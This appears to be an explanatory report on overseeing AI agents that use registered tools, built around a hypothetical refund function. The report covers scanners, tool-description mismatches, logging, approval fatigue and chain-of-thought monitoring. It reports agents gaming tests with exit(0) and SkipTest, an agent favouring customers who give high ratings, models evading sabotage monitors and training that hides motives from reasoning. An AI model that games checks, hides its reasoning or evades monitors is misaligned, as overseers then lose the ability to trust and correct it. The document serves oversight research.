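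The false alarms matter as much as the detection rates. Suppose the shop had downloaded its 500 tools, and five were malicious. At the rates in the table, the Sentry scanner would probably catch all five and also flag about 116 harmless ones. With 200 lines in each tool, the programmer would have about 48 hours of reading instead of 200. But only about one warning in 24 would be justified, and a reader who has dismissed 20 in a row may not give the next one much attention.

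A scanner that gave fewer warnings would miss more malicious skills. VirusTotal flagged 4 of the 4,000 harmless skills but caught only 21.6% of the malicious ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found a similar trade-off. A scanner's score also depends heavily on which attacks are in the test. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills that came from real attackers, because most of those used the same trick of telling the user or agent to install a fake helper program.

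### Watching a skill run

A sandbox can settle some cases that reading leaves open. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, had an agent try out 140 skills for up to five minutes each. It used made-up inputs and had instructions to skip dangerous actions and record why. The sandbox logged commands, network traffic and changes to files. A group of models then judged each skill, with different amounts of evidence:

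| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's own files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox records | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox records raised detection and removed most false alarms. Pattern matches alone made the models less likely to label skills malicious. Cisco's fixed-rule scanner caught 73 of the same malicious skills but flagged 33 of the harmless ones.

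A trial run shows only what happens during that run. A skill that misbehaves only in December would look harmless in a June test. Similarly, a sandbox test of the refund function with one ordinary claim would record one ordinary payment, which would give the tester no reason to try six claims.

### Models as reviewers

Language models can read code far faster than people, so the shop might have a model review all 500 tools. How well this works seems to depend a lot on what the model is given to compare the code with.

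The best results come from short programs with a written requirement. Farrag gave six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, short programs in Python and Java and asked whether each met its requirement. After labeling errors were corrected, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of the correct programs and wrongly accepted 1.0% of the faulty ones. In a batch of 100 programs, ten of them faulty, a reviewer with these error rates would catch nearly all ten and raise about three false alarms.

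When Farrag also asked for an explanation and a repair, false rejections rose to 5.9%, but the person reading the review could check both. Other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations for correctly rejected programs identified the actual fault. Of the repairs, 93.1% passed the tests.

Earlier results were much less encouraging. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reported that models frequently rejected correct code. In the Jin and Chen experiment that Farrag repeated, older models rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labeled correct when asked to explain and repair them. The newer models rejected 20.3% under the same scoring. Part of the remaining difference came from labeling errors, since some of the "correct" programs were faulty. Models still vary. In a test on hardware designs that Farrag cites, twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs.

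Reviewing changes to large programs is harder. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reviewing 174 real pull requests, each of which had introduced a known defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%, although the judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that judged the product by how useful its comments seemed would overestimate how many defects it caught.

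The models in that test were about a year old at publication, which probably explains some of the gap between the two sets of results. The tasks also differed. Farrag's reviewers had one short program and a requirement to check it against, while Pereira and colleagues' reviewers had a change to a large project and had to work out for themselves what might be wrong. The two GPT-5 models did better on serious defects than on less serious ones. GPT-5.2, when it could revise its own review, found 45.8% of the high-severity defects and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones. The two smaller open-weight models showed no clear difference by severity.

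Adding more reviewers helps less than expected, because models can share the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 model reviewers, some assigned to argue against the finding, all endorsed a report of a nonexistent security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The paper credits a single practical test, rather than better argument, with exposing its most instructive failure. If a model reports that the refund function pays the same order twice, the programmer can check this in a minute by running the function twice on one order.

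The shop could give a model reviewer both the refund function's code and the original three sentences. This would resemble Farrag's test, and the model would probably report that the code has no step for asking a colleague. If the model had only the code, it would have no requirement to check the code against.

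## Registered tools: what people see when code is called by name

A model reviewer can catch the missing instruction in the refund function if it has both the code and the original sentences. An agent that uses the function as a registered tool is normally given only its name, a list of inputs and usually a short description. The people who approve or monitor the agent's calls often see no more than that.

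### How a program becomes a tool

Suppose the shop's programmer registers the refund function as a tool on a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The server software takes the tool's name and inputs from the code, and its description from text the programmer supplies or from the function's docstring, an explanatory note at the top of the code. The agent's harness then retrieves the list of tools from the server and puts their names, inputs and descriptions in the model's context, while the code stays on the server.

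In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the result a visibility gap, because the model has to rely on the description as a summary of code it can't inspect. Of the 19,200 tools they collected from 2,214 public servers, 2,170 (11.3%) had no description. The refund function has no docstring, so it would also lack a description unless the programmer wrote one.

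The obvious source for a description is the old procedure:

```
name:         refund_damaged_order
inputs:       order number, damaged (yes or no), date of report
description:  Refunds damaged orders up to $50 reported within
              30 days. Asks a colleague if the account looks unusual.
```

The last sentence was an instruction when the agent worked from prose, but now it is a false claim about the code. This is probably worse than having no description, because an agent that reads "Asks a colleague" has a reason not to ask one itself, and a manager who reads it will conclude that the code still follows the rule.

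### How often descriptions are wrong

Shi and colleagues treat a tool as a pair, *T* = (*D*, *C*), where *D* is everything the model can read about the tool and *C* is its code. They count a mismatch when

Φ(*D*) ≠ Φ(*C*) or Ψ(*C*) ⊈ Ψ(*D*)

Here Φ stands for what the tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as files it changes or data it sends elsewhere. The second condition allows a tool to have fewer effects than its description mentions, but not more.

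To apply this to thousands of tools, the team built a checker that gathers the code behind each tool, following calls to other functions up to three levels deep. It then asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the description and the code are consistent and, separately, whether they are inconsistent. A third prompt settles any disagreement. Both questions are necessary because the model tends to give whichever answer the question suggests. In a sample of 400 real tools, asking only the first question caught 47% of the mismatches. Asking only the second caught all of them, but about a fifth of the warnings were false.

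Of the 17,030 tools with a description, 1,907, or 11.2%, had a mismatch. These are some of the team's examples:

| Description | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Submits an order to a trading exchange after the user approves a confirmation prompt | Submits the order at once |
| Converts a local PDF file to text | Uploads the file to an outside service |
| Repeats a message | Repeats the message and adds a secret key |
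| Gives a local weather forecast | Looks up exchange rates |

The first tool has the same fault as the refund tool. Its description includes a person's approval, but its code has no such step. The most common mismatch, at 35.4%, was a description that included something the code doesn't do. Undeclared effects made up another 24.8%.

The true rate may be somewhat higher. The researchers checked 200 flagged tools and 200 passed tools by hand, and found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. The misses affect the rate more than the false alarms do, because the checker passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. At those error rates, about 13% of the described tools would have a mismatch, and the checker would have found about 83% of them. The researchers' figure of 97% comes from the hand-checked sample, in which half the tools had been flagged. All these estimates are uncertain because they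 rest on only five misses.

About 35% of servers had at least one mismatched tool, but 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, so a company's risk depends a lot on whose tools it uses. The survey covers only Python servers with public code. A company that uses a tool on another company's private server can't check the tool's description against its code, and the owner can change the code without updating the description.

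MCP also has optional safety annotations, which are labels for facts such as whether a tool only reads data or can delete it. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a registry and got 195 of them running. None of the 2,766 tools on those servers had a fatal error in its formal list of inputs, but 58.8% lacked annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked collection. Developers reliably supply what the computer needs to call a tool, but are less reliable about supplying what an overseer would want to know. Even when a tool has annotations, the overseer has only the developer's word that they are accurate, as with descriptions.

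### The refund agent's log, before and after

Visibility at run time is how much of what an agent does reaches somebody who could still react. Consider the third of the six claims from the account opened yesterday. If a careful agent follows the prose procedure using simple tools, its log might look like this:

```
read_complaint(8843)    "My vase arrived broken"
view_photo(8843)        broken blue vase
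get_order(5522)         $49, delivered this morning
get_account(C310)       opened yesterday
list_refunds(C310)      two today, $49 each
ask_colleague(8843)     "New account, third broken vase today. Pay?"
```

With the registered tool, the same claim leaves three lines:

```
read_complaint(8843)    "My vase arrived broken"
view_photo(8843)        broken blue vase
refund_damaged_order(5522, damaged=yes, reported=today)    paid $49
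```

The tool still looks up the order, but the account and its past refunds are no longer checked. None of these steps appear in the log now, so a monitor who reads "paid $49" can't tell whether the tool checked the account, and would assume from the description that it did. If a careless agent had paid without looking at the account in the first log, a monitor who knew the procedure could have noticed the missing step.

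The agent can shorten the log further. Suppose customers tick a box on the complaint form to report damage. The agent could then write a script that goes through the day's complaints and calls the refund tool for each:

```
run_script(refunds.py)    "40 complaints: 31 paid, 9 refused"
```

All six payments for vases are somewhere in that line.

### What a script leaves on record

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a feature for such scripts, called programmatic tool calling. Anthropic's documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, gives the example of finding which of 20 employees exceeded their expense budgets. One script makes all 20 lookups, and the model receives only the names of those who overspent.

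The model writes a Python program, which runs in an isolated container. Whenever the program calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses and sends a request to the developer's application. The application runs the tool and returns the result, and the program continues. Each request has a "caller" field that identifies the program that made it, so the developer can record every tool call and where it came from.

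OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar system. The developer gets linked records of the program's code, each call it made and its final output. These programs have no direct network access and can reach other systems only through tools the developer has enabled. The call records therefore cover everything the program did to other systems, but not what each tool did internally.

How much a shop can see therefore depends on where the steps take place:

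| Arrangement | What the model receives | What the shop can record |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls to simple tools | Every result | Every call and result |
| Script that calls the shop's simple tools | The script's final output | The script, and every call and result |
| Registered tool on the shop's own server | The tool's final result | The call, and whatever the programmer makes the tool log |
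| Registered tool on another company's server | The tool's final result | The call, its inputs and its final result |

So a script can give the developer a full record while the model sees almost nothing. For the 40 complaints, the shop's application could log 40 calls to the refund tool, but no model would read them as they happened and notice that the same account number appeared six times.

In November 2025, when Anthropic proposed running MCP tools from code, it presented the model's limited view as a benefit. A model that needs five rows of a 10,000-row spreadsheet doesn't have to process the rest, and customers' details can stay out of its context. The harness can also replace email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders and restore the real ones in the next call. This gives customers more privacy, but if the shop relies on a second model to monitor what the agent reads, that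 model won't receive the hidden data either.

The savings depend on the work. In Anthropic's test of a project-management agent with 75 tools, scripts cut input tokens by about 38% without affecting accuracy. In customer-service tasks with only one or two calls at a time, scripts raised costs by about 8%. A shop that answers complaints one by one would gain little from scripts, so it has no strong reason to give up the fuller view. Both companies also advise against scripts when the model has to reason about each result before the next step.

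### Approving a bundle of actions

Separate calls also give a person a chance to refuse each one. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for actions that change data or need approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". If a program uses an MCP tool that requires approval, the system can pause the program until someone approves the call.

This protects the shop only if people read what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers,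 or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a mock project, so they had less to lose than a developer with real files. But they could see the dangerous command, an advantage that someone approving a registered tool lacks. A person asked to approve the refund tool sees a name, an order number and a date. Six such requests look ordinary however carefully the person reads them, and an automated check given the same information has the same problem.

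Approval by name can also cover code that doesn't exist yet. In June 2026, 49.5% of people who actively used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules named the program that runs Python, so they in effect approved any Python script the agent might write later.

However, bundling can make review easier. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users probably reject some plans because of the approach to the task rather than safety. But a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent is about to do as a whole, and people seem to engage with it.

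The shop's script could do this by looking up the 40 complaints and preparing the payments without making them. One screen would then list the 31 proposed refunds, grouped by account. Six $49 refunds to an account opened yesterday would be much easier to notice there than in six prompts spread over a morning. So whether the approver can see the steps in a bundle matters more than how many there are.

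### Logging inside the tool

Defenders of registered tools have a good reply to the loss of visibility, which is that the tool can keep its own log. A few extra lines of code would make the refund function write an entry for each claim:

```
account C310, order 5522, damaged yes, total $49, day 0, paid, code version 12
```

In some ways this is better than the agent's own log. Every entry has the same fields, so the shop can search a year of refunds for accounts with more than two in a day. Each entry also includes the version of the code, which an investigator needs to rerun a decision.

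But the log contains only what somebody decided to record. A programmer who forgot the rule about unusual accounts won't make the tool log that it skipped the rule. Someone who has the three sentences could still notice that no field covers the account's age, whereas an entry with only "paid $49" would reveal less.

If several agents use the tool at once, an investigator also has to be able to match each log entry to the agent's run and the call that produced it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems attach identifiers to the calls that a script makes, but inside a registered tool the programmer has to pass the identifier along. Logging can also fail. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists eight faults in which a server's logging was misconfigured, was broken or interfered with the server's other work. It lists many more faults, 133, in how servers defined and managed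 their tools, but a company may not discover that a log is broken until it needs to read it.

Records also have to last long enough to settle disputes. Anthropic keeps the data from a script's container for up to 30 days. The shop's customers have 30 days just to report damage, so a refund dispute could easily begin after the data is gone. The shop would have to save its own copies. These would contain the customer details that scripts can keep away from the model, and the shop would need rules about who may read them.

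### When agents reuse their own tools

The visibility gap can arise without any outside developer when agents write and store their own tools. An agent may write a tool for one task and later choose it for another because the description seems to fit. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the second task is more sensitive.

They gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, each pair built around a different type of security flaw. In one pair, the first task was to unpack an archive into a folder, and the agent could store a tool for doing so. In the second task, the archive might contain a file with a path leading outside the folder, so unpacking it could overwrite part of the operating system. A safe tool would check the paths. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each agent had handled the second task safely.

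The paper's introduction gives a rate of over 76% for the creation and reuse of vulnerable tools. In the detailed results, 76% is the rate for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight models. The average was 65.5%, and the lowest was 56%. On average, the stored tool itself had a flaw in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Testing every stored tool before reuse would therefore have missed almost half of the failures.

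Shao and colleagues also describe an agent that wrote a tool to find personal details in customer data, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. The agent later used the tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes, which together can identify a patient. A description such as "finds personal information" would have been fair for the customer data but misleading for the medical records, although the code had not changed. Someone who compared the description with the code when the agent stored the tool would have found nothing wrong.

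In a second experiment, the team tested tools from outside by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects. They asked agents to turn the 371 resulting samples into tools. The best of six models refused 7.3% of the samples, and GPT-4o refused only one. The models had the text of each project in their context, so lack of access to the code wasn't the main obstacle. When the researchers added an instruction to assess the project's safety first, the best model's refusal rate rose to 69%.

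In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated both experiments with 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In their version, the system compared each new task with the descriptions of the stored tools and offered the agent the three closest matches.

| | Shao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reuse of a stored tool, 25 cases | 56% to 76% | 24% to 56% |
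| Malicious projects not refused, 371 cases | 93% to 99.7% | 82% to 95% |

The newer models did better, but the ranges for tool reuse are less precise than they look. With 25 cases, each case is worth four percentage points. GPT-5.2's 24% is six unsafe cases, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 43%, so differences of a few cases between models mean very little.

Liu and colleagues also report that both rates were zero before the agents could expand their own toolsets. The zero for reuse is largely built in, because the measure counts a failure only if the agent reuses a stored tool, and an agent with no stored tools can't do that. The result is therefore not strong evidence that stored tools cause the danger. A better comparison would give the sensitive task to an agent that writes fresh code each time. Fresh code might have the same flaws, but the agent would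 write it with the current task in view.

The two studies are also not fully independent. Both come from Shanghai AI Laboratory and share several researchers, and both used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge tool reuse. If that model is too strict or misses certain failures, both sets of results contain the same error. The studies give good reason to think that agents reuse tools carelessly, but their percentages are rough.

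The first study also has a result that favours code. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and let it learn from records of its earlier cases. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then came to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its behaviour on test cases abruptly got worse. The shop's refund function would have kept to its limits of $50 and 30 days whatever the agent remembered. The agent could still have become too willing to answer "yes" to the question about damage, the one part of the decision the function leaves to it.

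### What auditing, monitoring and steering need

With enough effort, the shop could restore every step to its logs, but someone would still have to interpret them. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, studied this problem in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have some control over it.

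They begin with post-hoc auditing, which means investigating a finished run. One of the laboratory's tasks was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance that fly was typical, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they looked at how the agent had reached the answer. If the agent had stored this method as a tool called `compare_fly_speeds`, it could have repeated the shortcut on every later group of flies, and each log would have contained only one call and a plausible number.

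A complete record can be as hard to use as a sparse one. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, while answering a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. An investigator needs to trace a doubtful result back to the steps that produced it, which is easier with a short structured entry for each refund than with pages of messages.

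People monitoring an agent face the same difficulties and have less time. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing them a few signs they can act on instead of everything the agent does. A researcher in the laboratory checked one analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs should move in opposite directions as the fly walks, so if the lines rose and fell together, the data was wrong. A similar sign for the shop would be the number of refunds per account per day. For that, the refund tool only needs to report the account with each refund, not expose all its steps.

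Steering means setting an agent's task, permissions and limits before it starts. Registered tools suit this well. The shop could limit each account to two refunds a day, and the agent could not override the limit. But someone has to foresee a problem to write a limit for it. A programmer who had foreseen a new account reporting six broken vases would probably have written the check into the function.

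Passi and Singh's detailed cases come from one laboratory, whose expert staff were unusually interested in how the agents worked. Most companies would examine their agents less closely, which makes Passi and Singh's advice to employers more important. They recommend that a company adopt an agent system only on condition that it gets access to incident logs, independent assessment and fixed retention periods. When a tool runs on another company's server, a contract with these terms may be the only way to inspect it.

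They also recommend deciding in advance who may stop an agent. In the shop, the four people who answer customers are the most likely to hear that somebody has received six refunds for vases. They can't read or correct the refund function, but the programmer could give them a switch that turns off its payments.

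## Whether code shows what the agent was trying to do

After the switch stops the refund tool, somebody still has to decide whether to turn it back on. That decision may depend on why the tool behaved as it did. The shop can correct an honest mistake and move on, but if the tool's author wanted certain customers to get money without questions, the shop should also check everything else that author wrote.

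Evidence of effect, such as logs, payments and test results, shows what a step did. Evidence of intent is anything in the record that shows why the agent took the step. It comes mainly from the agent's written reasoning, and sometimes from code comments or messages to colleagues.

### One exception with three possible reasons

Suppose an agent rewrites the refund function and puts back the missing check on unusual accounts, but with an exception:

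```python
if order.customer not in LISTED:
    if account_looks_unusual(order.customer):
        return ask_colleague(order)
```

`LISTED` contains twelve customer numbers. When one of these customers has an unusual account, the function pays without asking anybody. The agent could have had any of these reasons:

| Explanation | What the agent might have written | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
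| A service tier | "Finance has already checked these wholesale accounts." | Keep the exception |
| A mistake | "These old accounts are only for testing, so the check can skip them." (They belong to real customers.) | Delete the exception |
| Favouritism | "These customers give high ratings when they get paid quickly." | Delete the exception and examine the agent's other tools |

The function, its payments, its log and its test results are identical in all three cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes and unsanctioned strategies among the things effective monitoring can detect. Here, a monitor could tell a mistake from an unsanctioned strategy only by knowing the agent's reasons.

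Code makes it easy to test why a particular claim was paid. The programmer can run the function on the same claim twice, once with the customer on the list and once without. If the function pays the first time and asks a colleague the second, being on the list caused the payment. Establishing this for an agent working from prose would take many trials. But the test doesn't show why the list exists.

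An investigator may be able to guess the agent's intent from the twelve names. If they all belong to wholesale customers with signed contracts, a service tier is the most likely explanation. This kind of guess relies on evidence of effect, and it will often be right. It is least reliable when different motives lead to the same choice. For example, the shop's most loyal customers may also leave the highest ratings, so an agent that wanted to reward loyalty and an agent that wanted ratings could produce the same list.

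The shop can use evidence of intent without deciding whether a language model has intentions the way a person does. If an agent writes that quick payments bring high ratings, and then exempts the customers who give high ratings, the shop knows what to fix.

### Catching an agent that skipped its tests

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports the first large test of how much written reasoning helps a monitor. The researchers monitored an agent while OpenAI was training it to program. The agent had to add features to existing programs and earned a reward when a set of automatic tests passed.

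The agent found two ways to earn the reward without doing the work. One was to call `exit(0)`, which ended the program before all the tests had run. The other was to raise `SkipTest`, which made the testing software skip tests. Both shortcuts spread to nearly every training task before the researchers fixed the flaws that allowed them.

The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, and it was tested in two versions. One saw everything the agent produced, including its reasoning. The other, an action-only monitor, saw only the tool calls and final outputs.

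| | Action-only monitor | Monitor with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| `exit(0)` cases caught | 40% | 93% |
| `SkipTest` cases caught | 80% | 97% |
| Both shortcuts together | 60% | 95% |
| Warnings that were right | 81% | 77% |

Out of 100 shortcuts, the action-only monitor would miss 40 and the other monitor would miss 5. The last row suggests that catching more shortcuts added few false alarms, but it is only a rough measure. The monitors looked for any misbehaviour, while the researchers counted a warning as right only if it concerned one of these two shortcuts, so a correct report of some other kind of cheating was counted as wrong.

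The action-only monitor had access to the code the agent wrote but still missed more than half of the `exit(0)` cases, perhaps because many legitimate programs contain the same line. In another case, the agent made a function called `verify` always return "true", which a programmer might do as a temporary placeholder. But this agent had written that a genuine solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the result, since the tests checked only one function.

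The researchers scored the monitors against a separate count of the two shortcuts, which they got from a simple text search of the code. So once people knew what to look for, they could find these cases without the agent's reasoning. The reasoning was more useful for discovering tricks that nobody was looking for yet. The monitor detected the `SkipTest` shortcut before the researchers did, and it also caught agents extracting the answers from leftover files. Similarly, the shop could search all 500 of its tools for exempted customers in a second, but only after somebody had thought of exemptions as a problem.

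GPT-4o is several generations old, and a current model would probably recognise more of these shortcuts from the code alone.

### Measuring how well a monitor can tell

OpenAI published a broader study in December 2025. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, asked how accurately a monitor can predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is doing harm. The written reasoning doesn't have to be a complete account of what happens inside the model, as long as it contains enough for the monitor to answer the question. The study used three kinds of test:

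| Kind of test | What the researchers did | What the monitor had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Changed one thing in the agent's input and measured whether its behaviour changed | Signs that the change influenced the agent |
| Process | Set problems with only a few known routes to the right answer | Signs that the agent took one of those routes |
| Outcome-property | Set tasks where the result exposes misbehaviour, such as impossible coding tasks whose tests nevertheless pass | Signs that the agent misbehaved |

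Intervention tests come closest to providing evidence of intent, because the monitor has to determine why behaviour changed as well as whether something happened. In one test, which resembles the case of the listed customers, the model gives advice on subjects such as personal finance, parenting and fitness, with or without a detail like the user's gender in its stored notes. If the advice changes, the monitor has to work out whether the detail was the reason.

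Such a test is hard to score because nobody can be certain why a model gave a particular answer. Guan and colleagues illustrate this with a four-option multiple-choice question. The model picks option D 25% of the time when it guesses without a hint, and 85% of the time with a hint that the answer is D. At least (85 − 25)/85, or 71%, of the D answers it gives with the hint must be due to the hint, but the researchers can't tell which ones. They therefore give the monitor full marks for detection if it flags at least 71% of the D answers. The programmer doesn't need such an estimate for the refund function, because they can rerun it with the customer removed from the list.

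The overall score for a monitor is

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

where the true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. (Intervention and process tests use slightly modified versions.) Suppose a monitor reads 100 records in which an agent favoured a customer and 100 in which it didn't. It flags 90 of the first group and wrongly flags 20 of the second, so its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that tossed a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flagged everything would score 1 × 0 = 0.

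The score doesn't depend on how common the misbehaviour is, which allows a fair comparison between models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it can make a monitor look better than it would to the people who read its warnings. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of misbehaviour cases and 99% of innocent ones scores 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. If only 10 of the shop's 1,000 refunds involved favouritism, that monitor would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10 innocent refunds, so about half its warnings would be wrong.

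In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, instead adjusts each monitor until it flags 5% of innocent runs, and then compares how much misbehaviour each one catches. With 40 innocent complaints a day, the shop would get two false alarms a day, which somebody could plausibly look into.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors given only a model's reasoning, with no tool calls, results or final answers, did much better than monitors given only its actions. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning tended to make a model easier to monitor. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

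The reasoning was least informative when misbehaving took no effort. In one set of tests, the agent's tools failed or essential information was missing, and the agent could misbehave just by claiming to have finished. Some agents did this without any sign of it in their reasoning. Adding twelve customers to a list also takes little effort, so an agent's reasoning may not reveal misbehavior there either.

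### When the reasons are in an older record

In both OpenAI studies, the agent reasoned and acted within a single run, so the monitor could read the agent's reasoning alongside its actions. Neither study tested an agent that stores a tool and uses it later. The consequences for stored tools are therefore inferred from how such tools work, and no experiment has confirmed them.

Suppose an agent writes the new refund function in March, and its reasoning includes the sentence about high ratings. In June, another agent handles a complaint from one of the twelve customers. It reasons that the vase is broken and the order is recent, and it calls the refund tool. That reasoning may be completely honest, but a monitor that reads all of it will find nothing about ratings, because the second agent has never seen the list. At 40 complaints a day, the shop would process 14,600 in a year, but the reason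 for the exception would appear only in the record of one session in March, if the shop still had it.

Asking the June agent wouldn't help much either, because it could only guess why somebody else had written the list in March. Guan and colleagues did find that monitors often did better when researchers asked the model follow-up questions and let the monitor read the reasoning behind its replies.

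Stored tools also weaken one of the main arguments for relying on written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why such reasoning might reveal misbehaviour. Models often reason in writing even when they don't have to, and hard enough tasks require it. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each token. To use the result of one long calculation in another, the model has to write it down and read it back. A complicated harmful plan, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, should therefore leave traces in the reasoning.

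A stored tool can replace that written working memory. An agent that has reasoned through 20 steps can save them as a program, and the next agent needs only enough reasoning to choose that tool. Written reasoning is therefore necessary for devising the plan, but much less so for carrying it out.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, provides some indirect evidence for this. OpenAI gave the model ordinary programming work in a copy of the company's own systems, along with secret instructions to commit sabotage, such as disabling monitoring. In one version of the test, the model had to work out how to do this, and in another it received step-by-step instructions. Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at evading a monitor that saw only its reasoning, particularly when it had the step-by-step instructions. A stored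 tool would leave the model even less to think about, because the model wouldn't have to carry out the steps itself.

Defenders of reasoning-based monitoring can reply that somebody still has to work out the plan once, and a monitor can catch it then. OpenAI's results support this for hard problems. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while doing programming work, and to hide the answers in its code. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw the whole record always detected this. An organization that wants to use its agents' reasoning should therefore look most closely at the sessions in which the agents write or change a tool.

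*Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay from September 2026, doubts that this protection extends so far. It compares the model's reasoning to the notebook of a revolutionary who knows the secret police will read it, but can still use it to record train schedules and the price of eggs. An agent planning the exception could likewise write several pages about customer numbers and database fields without mentioning ratings.

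The agent may not need to write out its reasoning to make the exception. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions don't require written reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important work. An agent that can issue refunds needs very little thought to favour somebody. Whether the procedure is in natural language or code, the shop therefore can't rely much on the agent needing to think out loud, and depends mostly on its habit of doing so.

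Instructions written in prose can also leave out their reasons. A skill file that said "Don't check the accounts of listed customers" would reveal no more about the motive than the code does. But an agent following it would read the instruction each time it handled a complaint from one of those customers, and might, in its reasoning, question the instruction or guess at its purpose.

### Reasoning that leaves out the motive

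A stronger objection is that written reasoning may not contain the motive even when the agent writes the tool. Developers can cause this through training. Baker and colleagues rewarded an agent for reasoning that showed no sign of cheating. A little of this training made the agent more capable, and it cheated no more than before, but with further training it learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while it continued to cheat.

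Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The reasoning became much shorter, and some of it eventually consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel". Filler like this would at least make an overseer suspicious, whereas reasoning that looks normal but leaves out the motive is harder to detect.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google produced this effect by accidentally subjecting a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of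 shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% refers to how often the model used certain terms, not to the share of shortcuts it concealed. At the end, its reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the language about shortcuts stayed roughly level, which suggests the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

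If the developer of the shop's agent had penalised any mention of ratings, the agent might write the same exception without giving a reason. The case of the listed customers is especially vulnerable to this. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

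Some models can also leave things out of their reasoning when asked. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker of OpenAI concluded that models' control over their own reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time. OpenAI tests this control by giving a model a question and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In one test, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, and it wrote about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug before giving the right answer.

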